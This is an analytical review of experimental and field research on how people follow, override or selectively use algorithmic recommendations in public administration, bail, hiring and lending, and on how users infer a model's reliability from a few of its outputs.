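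Even the overall result of the second study is weak. The 3.7-point gap amounts to about 14 people, and it is statistically significant in a one-sided test for the predicted direction (p = 0.042) but not in the usual two-sided test (p = 0.083). The 8.6% for Dutch surnames also looks unusually low, which may explain part of the gap. In the first study, where every teacher had a Dutch surname, 11.7% of participants dismissed the lowest-scoring one, nearly the same as the 12.3% who dismissed El Amrani in the second. The comparison is not exact, because the first study's figure includes participants of any descent.

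A more basic limit of the design is that El Amrani always had the lowest score and no participant decided without scores. Some people might have been readier to dismiss her whatever her score was, which would be discrimination unrelated to how they used the advice. A version in which she sometimes had the highest score would help, because people who relied on scores selectively should discount a high score for her more than the same score for a colleague with a Dutch name.

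### Whether a scandal explains the reversal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the civil servants' results to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm to pick out high-risk applicants for staff to check, and nationality was one of its criteria. Officials wrongly accused many families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality, and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in mid-January 2021, and the survey began on 2 February. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of a public body using algorithms.

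The scandal is a good explanation for why civil servants in the third study followed the score less often when it came from an algorithm (4.8%) than when it came from consultants (8.6%). Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance (6.9% and 8.8%). But this comparison is about distrust of algorithms and doesn't show why the civil servants were more lenient towards El Amrani. They were about as lenient when the score came from consultants, so if the scandal caused that leniency, it must have made them wary of ethnic discrimination in general.

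Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies, because their estimates of the surname's effect differ by nearly three standard errors. The civil servants were older and better educated than the second study's participants, but neither age nor education reliably changed the effect of the surname in that study. The third study always gave the low-scored teacher the best written evaluation, whereas the second did so only for some participants. This is unlikely to matter much, since the second study found a similar pattern either way. Professional training might have made the civil servants fairer, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt it, because other research has found discrimination among trained officials.

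Another explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that the civil servants wanted to look fair. They answered through a panel with links to the government, weeks after a discrimination scandal had brought the government down, and the surname El Amrani among typical Dutch ones may have revealed the purpose of the experiment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc accept that this is plausible but prefer to interpret the answers as an authentic reaction to the scandal. Their data cannot show which explanation is right. The third study changed both the participants and the date, so a survey of ordinary citizens in the same month would have been a useful comparison. In either case, the civil servants' answers may be a poor guide to how they would treat a real teacher a few years later.

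### Risk scores in American courts

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc took the idea of selective adherence partly from research on American criminal justice. In experiments that Green and Chen published in 2019, laypeople read details of arrests and predicted whether the defendant would reoffend, with or without an algorithm's risk assessment. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants followed the algorithm more when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one, a pattern Green and Chen called "disparate interactions".

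Someone who copied every prediction would not produce this pattern, so it is better evidence of stereotyping than unequal decisions alone would be. The experiments also included a condition without advice, which the Dutch studies lacked. However, participants may have followed some predictions more often only because they already agreed with them. The interpretation also depends on whether the Black and white defendants' cases were otherwise alike. In a similar task the same year, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi found that predictions did not significantly change participants' decisions, even when participants learned how accurate the predictions were or had an incentive to be right.

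Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report that, in Stevenson's (2018) data on real bail cases in Kentucky, judges were more likely to accept low risk scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for Black defendants. The judges set bail by phone, and even before June 2011 they could hear whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. A new law then added a recommendation not to require money for release if the risk was low or moderate. Stevenson found that more defendants went free at first, but that this effect had almost disappeared within a few years.

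*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) examined the same reform using about 142,000 cases. High-risk defendants received no recommendation before or after the change, so they served as a comparison group. The recommendation raised the share of decisions without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the reform, judges had treated low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races similarly. Afterwards, white defendants in these categories were about 10 points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail.

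Black defendants had higher risk scores on average, so fewer of them qualified for the lenient recommendation. Albright calculates that if judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to avoid money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so most of it came from judges' departures from the recommendation.

Most of this apparent selective adherence came from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. When Albright let the response to the reform vary by judge in the analysis, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. The judges who changed their decisions most tended to work in counties with few Black defendants. Stevenson had similarly found no remaining change in racial disparities after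 accounting for differences between courts.

Combined figures can show a racial gap even when no judge takes race into account. Suppose one judge hears 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and the recommendation raises the rate of lenient decisions by 20 percentage points for both groups. Another judge hears 500 of each, and the recommendation raises the rate by only 5 points for both groups. Across the two courts, the rate rises by 14.6 points for white defendants and 7.5 points for Black defendants.

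Albright suggests that a judge who follows a recommendation to release a defendant can share the blame with the legislature if the defendant then commits a crime. Judges in racially mixed counties may expect less of this protection, perhaps because the public scrutinises leniency more closely there. Stereotypes could still affect how judges respond to recommendations, through voters' reactions or through a judge's view of the county's defendants as a whole. But the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether the county was rural, so something else about more urban courts could explain the link.

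### Copying a biased model in hiring

The clearest evidence of copying comes from *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), in which 528 people in the United States screened résumés for 16 occupations. Half the occupations were well paid, such as construction manager, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the candidates, two white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included mainly to check attention and disguise the study's purpose. Participants who left out the fifth candidate therefore had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

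Without recommendations, participants favoured white candidates 49% of the time for high-status jobs and 41% of the time for low-status jobs, and balanced recommendations made no significant difference. The researchers then showed participants simulated AI recommendations that favoured one group. In the most biased versions, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The favoured group did not always match the common stereotype that links white people with high-status jobs.

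| Job and candidates the AI recommended | Fits the stereotype? | Participants favouring the recommended group |
|---|---|---|
| High status, white only | Yes | 90% |
| High status, non-white only | No | 91% |
| Low status, non-white only | Yes | 86% |
| Low status, white only | No | 85% |

Participants followed the AI almost equally often whether its preference fitted the stereotype or went against it, so they did not seem to rely on it selectively. They copied milder bias too. For high-status jobs, Wilson and colleagues included a version of the AI that favoured white candidates 74% of the time, a rate they took from tests of real language models. Participants who saw this version favoured white candidates 75% of the time. When the researchers reversed the AI's preference, participants' choices reversed too.

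Wilson and colleagues also measured participants' own stereotypes with an implicit association test, which compares how quickly people sort words and pictures in different pairings. Participants linked white people with high status more readily than they did the other groups. Neither their test scores nor their stated beliefs about the groups helped to predict whom they chose. That is what one would expect if participants were copying the AI, though such a test may be too crude to detect a small effect of stereotypes. Stereotypical choices were up to 13 percentage points less common among participants who took the test before screening, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically reliable. This difference was in their choices overall, so it does not show that the test helped them resist a biased AI.

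Participants who later said that the recommendations had not been important to them were more selective. On average, these participants changed their choices by 4 points when severely biased recommendations fitted the stereotype, but by 49 points when they went against it. This is the reverse of selective adherence, and it resembles the Dutch civil servants' leniency towards El Amrani. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice bias more easily when it takes a familiar form. The finding needs a separate test because it comes from an exploratory analysis, and participants judged the recommendations' importance only after making their choices.

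Participants in Wilson's experiment had equally good candidates and little time, so they had no strong reason to reject a recommendation, and following it in any one case was not a mistake. The Dutch participants had a written evaluation that contradicted the score, and only about one in ten followed the score, even though the researchers had called it 95% accurate. The two tasks differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that people follow recommendations most when they have little other information. Recruiters who know a job well might follow them less than Wilson's participants, who came from an online panel.

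How much a fairer model would help also depends on whether people copy its recommendations or adhere to them selectively. In the hiring experiment, balanced recommendations were enough to bring participants' choices close to balance. In Kentucky, every defendant with a given score received the same recommendation, but the racial gap grew because judges did not all follow it to the same extent. An audit of the model alone would have missed most of that gap.

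People may copy a model's predictions less if they can see that it is biased. Wilson and colleagues report that Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) studied recommendations that favoured German or Turkish candidates and found that people relied on them less when they noticed the bias. Wilson and colleagues' participants had little chance to notice, since each saw only two scenarios with biased recommendations. An explanation could make bias visible in a single case, for instance by highlighting gender-related words in an applicant's biography, but the same prediction might look sound if the explanation highlighted only words about the job. Wilson and colleagues cite Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2024), among others, as evidence that the effect of explanations on over-reliance often depends on the type of explanation. A person who rejects every prediction with a gendered word highlighted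 will also reject some that are correct.

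## Credit decisions: when lenders depart from a model's score

A credit model estimates the risk that an applicant will default, and the lender chooses a cut-off above which it refuses the loan. Suppose a loan earns a bank €100 if the borrower repays and costs it €400 if the borrower defaults. The bank breaks even at a risk of 20%, because 0.8 × 100 = 0.2 × 400, so it sets the cut-off there. Many lenders also let their staff approve an applicant who is over the cut-off, refuse one who is under it, or change the amount and the interest rate.

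An override can improve on the model's score if the officer has relevant information that the model doesn't use. Economists call this soft information: facts that are hard to put into a database, such as a shopkeeper's standing with suppliers or a good explanation for an old lawsuit. The further the applicant is from the cut-off, the stronger the information has to be. Suppose the cut-off is a 20% risk of default. By Bayes' rule, an applicant the model puts at 25% reaches the cut-off if the officer learns a fact that is a third more common among repayers than among defaulters. For an applicant at 50%, the fact must be four times as common among repayers.

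A loan officer can mistake a prejudice for soft information. An officer who finds an applicant trustworthy may have noticed something real, or may just be comfortable with someone of the same background. The file will show an override in either case.

### Borrowers who never got the loan

A lender has repayment records only for the loans it made. It eventually learns whether an officer was right to approve someone the model would have refused, but never whether an officer was right to refuse someone the model would have approved. An officer who wrongly distrusts a group of applicants can therefore go on refusing them for years without seeing a case that contradicts the belief.

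The approved loans give some indirect evidence of whether an officer's refusals were well judged. Suppose the model correctly puts the risk of default at 10% for 100 applicants, and the officer refuses 20 of them. If the officer has spotted real danger signs, the 20 might include 6 of the 10 future defaulters, which leaves 4 defaults among 80 loans, or 5%. If the officer chose on grounds unrelated to risk, the 20 would include about 2 defaulters, and the remaining loans would still default at about 10%. The bank can tell these cases apart without knowing whether the refused applicants would have repaid, but only if the model's 10% was right. Models usually learn from loans that earlier officers approved, so the bank can't take that for granted.

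Economists also look for favouritism by comparing default rates between groups of borrowers. A lender who demands less of one group will approve its riskier members, so that group's loans should default more often. But average default rates can also differ when a lender holds every group to the same standard. Suppose a bank rejects anyone whose risk of default is above 20%. If half of one group's approved borrowers have a 5% risk and half a 15% risk, while all of another group's have a 5% risk, the first group will default twice as often even though the bank hasn't favoured it. A test for favouritism should therefore compare borrowers who only just got a loan.

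### Bankers choosing between strangers

Researchers at the European Commission avoided the problem by recording every applicant's behaviour before anyone chose between them. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for work, and played a trust game as a stand-in for borrowing. In the game, each received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which the experimenters tripled. The applicant could return anything from 0 to 300 points to the lender and keep the rest. On average, applicants returned 108.

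The researchers trained two kinds of model to pick the best applicants. The "fair" kind used age, education, income and an "interview" score from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" kind also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The bankers decided whom to lend to, and the personnel staff decided whom to hire. The performance of one applicant they chose determined their pay. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. Those with an AI saw a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics and an overall grade. The researchers told them which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them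 to discriminate.

The advice had little influence. Even when the overall grades were two steps apart, the professionals chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more than the generic one and did not rate it as any fairer.

The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), shows what the professionals' choices earned and what the AI's recommendations would have earned.

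| AI available | Bankers: points repaid by own choices | Bankers: points if they had followed the AI | Personnel staff: sums done by own choices | Personnel staff: sums if they had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 109.1 | – | 59.1 | – |
| Fair | 107.2 | 114.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Generic | 109.8 | 119.8 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Without an AI, the professionals did no better than random selection, and having one did not improve their results. The benefit they missed was probably smaller than the table implies. The researchers trained the models on the same 528 people the professionals chose between, and did not test the models on a separate set. A model can partly memorise the people in its training data, and including gender and nationality makes this easier. The table may therefore also overstate how much accuracy the fair model lost.

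### Whether the professionals used the AI selectively

Without AI, the professionals tended to choose women over men and Germans over Italians. The preference for women disappeared when they used the fair AI. According to the 2024 paper, the generic AI turned it into a preference for men, though in the full report this reversal appears mainly among male professionals. The generic AI also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians, while the fair AI changed their treatment of Italians little.

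Before choosing, each professional also said which characteristics they preferred in an applicant and how much each one mattered. These preferences predicted their choices about equally strongly with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues wanted to test the worry that even unbiased advice might help people discriminate more precisely, and this result counts against it.

Yet the 2024 paper concludes that the professionals overrode the fair AI to favour applicants who suited their preferences, and followed the generic AI more when its preferences matched their own. Both findings could occur without selective adherence. As with the Dutch police officers, people who ignore an AI completely will still appear to follow it more often when it recommends what they prefer. If the professionals were using the advice selectively, their preferences should have affected their decisions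 more with an AI than without one, and the experiment showed no consistent sign of that.

The full report is also inconsistent about whether the generic AI influenced Italian or German professionals more. One passage says the AI's bias against Italians had more effect on the Italian professionals, who had not been biased against Italians before. Another says the AI influenced the Germans more. Only the second claim would suggest that people follow an AI more readily when it shares their leanings.

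The paper also describes the professionals as averse to algorithms. They gave the AI's advice little weight, but nobody in the experiment received the same advice from a person, so they may have preferred their own judgement to anyone else's.

The overrides can't have added soft information, because the professionals saw only what was on the screen. The only information they had that the fair AI lacked was each applicant's gender and nationality. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants said that people were better at judging individual situations and qualities such as how someone comes across in an interview, but the experiment gave them no chance to show this.

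The trust game is also a poor substitute for lending. Real borrowers often default because they have run out of money, whereas everyone in the game had 300 points and only had to decide how much to share. A banker's experience of judging income and debts would do little to help predict generosity. The results are better evidence about how professionals respond to graded advice on an unfamiliar task than about how well they make credit decisions.

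### Indian lenders before and after automated choice

*How Costly Are Cultural Biases?* (D'Acunto, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses data on real loans from an Indian website where individuals lend to one another. Lenders at first chose borrowers themselves. Some later switched on an automated tool that proposed borrowers, picking at random among those at a given level of risk.

When lenders chose borrowers without the tool, they favoured people of their own religion and discriminated against low-caste borrowers. Their loans to favoured groups had default rates 8% higher than those made with the tool, and returns 7.3 percentage points lower. If lenders had known something useful about people from their own community, these loans should have done better than those made with the tool. D'Acunto and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the riskiest borrowers from the favoured groups, who only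 just qualified for a loan, as we would expect if lenders applied a lower standard to those groups.

Because the tool ignored religion and caste, it also lent to people whom the lender would have passed over, and their repayments fill part of the gap in the records. However, lenders chose when to switch the tool on, and one who did so after a run of bad loans might have had better luck afterwards anyway. That would not easily explain why the losses were concentrated in favoured groups, or why the results came mainly from lenders in places with a history of hostility between communities. The size of the effect is less certain, since an earlier draft by D'Acunto and colleagues (2021) put the difference in defaults at 32%.

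The lenders' reaction to the tool helps show what kind of prejudice this was. Lenders who dislike a group should reject its members even when the tool recommends them, while lenders who only overestimate the group's risk, as in the model of stereotypes, might accept them once a source they trust rates them as safe. According to the abstract of the 2026 journal version, reprinted by Alpha Architect, lenders rarely overrode matches with groups they had previously discriminated against. The researchers take this as evidence of mistaken beliefs. It could also mean that lenders had stopped looking closely at individual borrowers, in which case their returns would change in the same way but they would learn nothing about the groups they had avoided.

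Loan officers sometimes favour applicants they might be expected to disadvantage, such as women. In an experiment with a digital lender in Pakistan, Kisat found that officers approved more women once they could see applicants' gender. When officers and an algorithm reviewed the same applications with identities removed, the algorithm's choices had 17% fewer defaults than the officers'. In *Human-Algorithmic Bias*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found that staff at a small-loan company favoured women, partly from preference and partly from mistaken beliefs. In simulations, removing either cause made lending fairer and more profitable. Algorithms trained on the staff's decisions were less biased than the staff.

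### Giving lenders more room to disagree

In these studies, people choosing alone did worse than the machine. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested whether people can improve on the machine's recommendation. They studied 428 companies that let business customers pay for goods later. The companies subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network scored each customer and recommended how much credit to allow. At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the companies a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. The instructions were to use it for their "expertise and private information".

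Companies with the slider moved further from the recommendations but did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and shifted credit from the safest customers to those with lower scores. Over the next two months, the share of their lending that fell into arrears dropped by 13% more than in the other companies.

This is good evidence that the lenders' adjustments were informative. Because the researchers assigned the slider at random, they could compare whole portfolios without knowing how any refused customer would have behaved. Customers usually keep buying and paying after a lender cuts their limit, so the records still show whether the cut was justified.

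The benefit was confined to private companies with no social media accounts. For private companies that had them, and for companies listed on the stock market, the model did as well on its own. This fits the idea that discretion is useful when the lender has information that the model lacks. If lenders were acting only on prejudice, there would be no obvious reason for their changes to help just when a company had no social media accounts. However, the follow-up was short, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Some adjustments could also have reflected only a lender's likes and dislikes, even if results improved on average.

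Lenders did worse than the model when several suppliers were competing for a customer, and those customers paid less reliably. But companies with the slider also had a much larger rise in sales orders, so they may have knowingly accepted more defaults to win business.

### Soft information and Friday afternoons

*The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a December 2025 study by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, examines the factors behind overrides at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company let an AI decide every application from 2021 until mid-2023. When regulators capped interest rates, the AI could no longer charge risky borrowers more, so it refused more of them than the company wanted. The company then hired loan officers to make the final decision after reading the AI's report and holding a half-hour online meeting with the applicant.

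The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that the officers approved in 2024. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the company would have earned by following the AI's recommendation. The officers' decisions earned more in 52% of cases, but on average they lowered profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent.

Officers' decisions were more profitable when their written comments were longer or mentioned details such as the borrower's suppliers, family support, the reason for a lawsuit or a recommendation from an existing client. This link was stronger among loans that the AI would have refused, where the officer most needed a good reason to approve. An officer who has already decided to approve a loan might look for such details afterwards to justify it, but that alone should not make the loans perform better.

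Factors unrelated to the borrower's prospects also affected the officers' decisions. Their decisions were less profitable when they had a personal connection with the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and at the end of the day on Fridays, when they might have had a weekly target to meet. They also did worse with complicated applications and when they were likely to be tired. Together, the measures of complexity and tiredness explained more of the variation in the officers' results than soft information did. A bank's costly overrides may therefore have causes other than stereotypes or stubbornness.

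In a randomised experiment on car loans, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025, *Rise of the Machines*) found that an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit per loan than human staff and had 6.8% fewer defaults. Staff did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones. The gap was wider where their incentives were most likely to conflict with the lender's.

Chen and colleagues' figures cover only approved loans, so they measure how well the officers did when they were more generous than the AI, but not how many good borrowers the officers turned away against its advice.

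Soft information may also be getting less reliable. In *From Signal to Noise*, Lu, Dhillon and colleagues had 59 professional evaluators assess 1,000 small-loan applications, and varied the share written with a language model's help. When the share was 15% to 30%, evaluators approved more of the good borrowers without increasing defaults. At 60% to 75%, the applications were so alike that evaluators put in less effort, became more cautious and made worse decisions.

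### Disagreeing at the right time

Overrides help only when the model is wrong. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a field experiment with a large Asian small-loan company, varying how much information its evaluators saw and whether the machine explained its recommendations. The evaluators reduced defaults below the machine's level when they had both plenty of information and explanations. With only one of the two, they did not improve on the machine. Lu and Zhang think the combination made evaluators reconsider the case and connect details they had overlooked. It also narrowed the gap between how they treated men and women, which suggests that they were not using the extra thought to justify a prejudice.

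In a related experiment, Wang, Zhang and Lu (*The Power of Disagreement*, 2025) asked evaluators to decide on each application before and after seeing the algorithm's recommendation. The final decisions were better than those the evaluators or the algorithm made alone. Evaluators disagreed more often with an algorithm whose way of deciding differed from theirs, but this did not improve the final decisions. Evaluators did better when they reacted to contradictions within the algorithm's reasoning, for example when the factors it highlighted did not fit the case. Lu told Arizona State University (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the gains came from a small number of well-aimed corrections and that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

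Evaluators can cite their own disagreement with the algorithm as a reason to override it in any conflicting case, and in this experiment that reason had no value. Inconsistency within the algorithm's own output is a reason that does not depend on what the evaluator already thought, which makes the distinction useful for understanding confirmation bias.

Wang and colleagues counted correct refusals as well as correct approvals, and Lu reports that evaluators rejected fewer good borrowers. Both measures require repayment outcomes for every applicant, including those the evaluators rejected. A lender can get these outcomes by funding every applicant in a trial or by using old loans that have already ended. Using old loans is cheaper, but they include only people who were approved at the time.

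Knowledge of lending can also help people spot a model's mistakes. In *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI and task performance* (2022), Dikmen and Burns had non-experts invest in a simulated lending market with an AI assistant, and gave some of them background knowledge that experts considered important. Those participants relied less on the assistant when it was wrong and trusted it less, but their investments did no better overall.

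### Decisions that aren't only about default

Researchers can use default data to judge an override only if avoiding default is the lender's main aim. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated government decisions, some about home-improvement loans. Participants who saw a risk score became less willing to accept any given level of risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%.

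The score made participants give more weight to the risk of default relative to the purpose of the loan, and neither new information nor prejudice explains that change. An official who overrode the score to help a family in a dangerous house might raise the default rate and still be doing the job properly. Anyone judging the decision by repayment records would count it as a mistake.

European law gives banks a reason to find out what their officers' overrides achieve. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues explain in *Crediting Humans* (2025) that the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau Schufa, that a decision can still count as fully automated if the person making it "draws strongly" on a score. A bank therefore can't avoid the restrictions on automated decisions by having an officer sign whatever the model recommends. In guidance from September 2025, the EU's data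 protection supervisor goes further and treats human oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment departed from the AI often enough to show that they were not rubber-stamping it, but they would have failed the supervisor's test.

A count of overrides alone therefore can't show a bank whether its officers' refusals are sound. The bank also needs some of the missing outcomes, which it could get by lending to a random sample of the applicants whom officers refused against the model's advice. With the profit and loss figures from the start of this section, 200 such loans at a true risk of 10% would produce about 20 defaults and a profit of €10,000. If the officers were right and the true risk was 30%, there would be about 60 defaults and a loss of €10,000, so the bank could easily tell the two cases apart.

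## Judging a model's reliability from a few of its outputs

Users who don't know how often a model is right have to estimate it from the few outputs they have seen.

Suppose a loan officer thinks that a new model is equally likely to be 90% accurate or 70% accurate, and its first five predictions turn out to be correct. A 90% accurate model would get all five right 59% of the time, and a 70% accurate model 17% of the time. The odds that the officer has the better model are therefore only 3.5 to 1, a probability of 78%. If the sixth prediction is wrong, the odds drop to about 1.2 to 1, because the worse model makes three times as many errors. If the model really is 90% accurate, it typically takes about 26 predictions to reach odds of 20 to 1.

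Five correct answers out of five look like the record of an excellent model, and a person who judges by resemblance will overlook how small the sample is. Short records are even less useful for distinguishing between very good models. A model that is 99% accurate is only 2.3 times as likely to give twenty correct answers in a row as one that is 95% accurate.

### Agreement in place of accuracy

The officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, but can see immediately whether the model agrees with their own judgement. Agreement can be evidence of the model's quality, but it is weaker than evidence from outcomes. If the officer is right 80% of the time and the model's errors are independent of the officer's, five agreements in a row favour the 90% accurate model by 2.4 to 1.

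When errors overlap, an officer who judges models by how often they match the officer's own judgements can choose the worse of two models. Suppose the officer gets 20 of 100 cases wrong. A model that makes the same 20 mistakes will agree with the officer every time and correct none of them. A 90% accurate model with independent errors will agree in only 74 cases, but it will be right in 18 of the 20 that the officer gets wrong.

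In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) gave 301 online workers a similar choice. The workers had to predict whether people at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. For each case, they made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer, without ever learning who was right. People tend to feel confident about the first 20 cases, but the majority's answer is wrong in 6 of them. Each participant saw predictions from one of three models. All three models were 70% accurate, but they matched the majority's answer in 40%, 70% and 100% of these cases, respectively.

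In the next 10 cases, the three models made identical predictions. Participants whose model had agreed with them most were more likely to switch to its answer than those whose model had agreed least, by about half a standard deviation. This held whether the model was right or wrong, and they also rated it more accurate, competent and understandable. Yet the model that agreed least had been right in all six cases that most people got wrong, while the one that agreed most had been wrong in all six.

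The inference was understandable given what participants knew, but they mistook confident answers for correct ones. Participants in Bregolin and colleagues' study mostly failed to draw such an inference, perhaps because they had no opinions of their own about the coloured balls.

In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right 50% or 80% of the time. Participants' reliance then depended mostly on that figure and no longer on how often they agreed with the model. A third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Confident disagreement reduced reliance only if people had also been confident in most of the cases where they agreed. Giving people an accuracy figure therefore seems to be an easy remedy, but the figure can't show which of two equally accurate models would catch the user's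 mistakes.

### Machines that make human mistakes

Outcome feedback does not entirely remove people's preference for models similar to themselves. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) compared simulated decision aids that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. The researchers first had 305 people judge ages from photographs and predict reoffending and speed-dating choices, to find out which cases people get wrong. Some aids then made errors only in the cases people found hardest, and others only in the easiest.

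Another 596 people used an aid for 25 cases with feedback after each one, learned its overall score, and then used it for 25 more without feedback. They rated the aids with human-like errors as more useful and predictable than the aids with errors unlike a human's, and estimated their accuracy about 6 percentage points higher. They were also more willing to change their minds when an aid with human-like errors contradicted them.

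| | Aid with human-like errors | Aid with unhuman errors |
|---|---|---|
| Advice contradicted the first answer | 26% of cases | 57% of cases |
| Person then switched to the advice | 43% of contradictions | 26% of contradictions |
| Switches as a share of all cases | 11% | 15% |

The greater willingness to switch was partly justified. When a person and an aid disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right. The aids were on average about 12 percentage points more accurate than the participants, and an aid that rarely disagrees can have such a lead only if it is right in most of the disagreements. The reported figures imply that the aids with human-like errors were right in roughly 73% of disagreements, compared with about 61% for the aids with unhuman errors.

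But participants were also easier to mislead when an aid's errors were human-like. According to the study's estimates, they switched from a correct answer to the aid's wrong one 34% of the time, compared with 12% for an aid with unhuman errors. Mistakes on easy cases are easier to spot. Overall, the aids that participants rated lower improved participants' accuracy slightly more, because those aids offered more corrections.

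### From hard problems to easy ones

People also take some errors as worse signs than others. *Judging by difficulty* works well when the one being judged is a person. A student who fails an easy sum is probably weak at mathematics, but a strong student may fail a hard problem. Suppose strong students solve 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and weak students solve 80% and 20%. A weak student is then ten times as likely as a strong one to fail an easy problem, but only twice as likely to fail a hard one. A strong student is three times as likely as a weak one to solve a hard problem, but only about 1.2 times as likely to solve an easy one.

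Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people reason about AI as they do about other people, which the paper calls "human projection". The researchers gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, a language model from 2023. ChatGPT solved 82% of them, but its success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Another group of participants then earned money for predicting how ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who had failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of success by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one, and were more impressed when it solved a hard problem.

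The same pattern appears with other systems. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites a 2006 finding that people underestimate object detectors that fail on images that look easy. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports that Papenmeier and colleagues found that people thought a model was less accurate when it made errors on tasks described as easy.

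In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether experience corrects the expectation. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. After 60 choices with feedback, 34% of participants still assigned both kinds of problem to an AI that had a name and typed out its answers, compared with 15% when the same AI was presented as a "black box". With the named AI, 55% of participants found the best policy, compared with 73% with the black box. These figures come from only 117 people, but they suggest that making an AI seem human encourages people to expect it to have human strengths and weaknesses.

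Dreyfuss and Raux also showed 905 current or expectant parents some useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is no help, but it is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw understandable mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw stranger ones. Dreyfuss and Raux consider this an overreaction, since most of the chatbot's answers were very useful. Their evidence shows that a good chatbot can make strange mistakes, but it doesn't rule out that bad chatbots make more of them. If they do, the parents had some reason to be put off.

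### Expectations across subjects

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied a wider range of questions, drawn from 79 tasks including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they kept their original estimate. The researchers therefore looked for pairs that did lead people to revise, and collected 18,972 judgements in all. People seemed to generalise between related subjects, such as chemistry and metabolism, and to react more to wrong answers than to right ones.

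These expectations were sometimes badly wrong. Llama-2, an older model, correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but could not tell which of two simple stories described a clear wrong. It also correctly tracked the positions of players in a football match but failed a nearly identical problem. In both cases, people who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would answer the other question correctly.

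Vafa and colleagues then compared eight language models. GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best for users willing to rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong. It fitted worst for users who required 99% confidence, and the researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence. The second result is fragile because the score at that threshold depends almost entirely on how much people doubted that a model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. That doubt averaged about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for the best-scoring small model, in a sample of 500 question pairs. The researchers also estimated people's beliefs with a statistical model instead of asking them about each language model.

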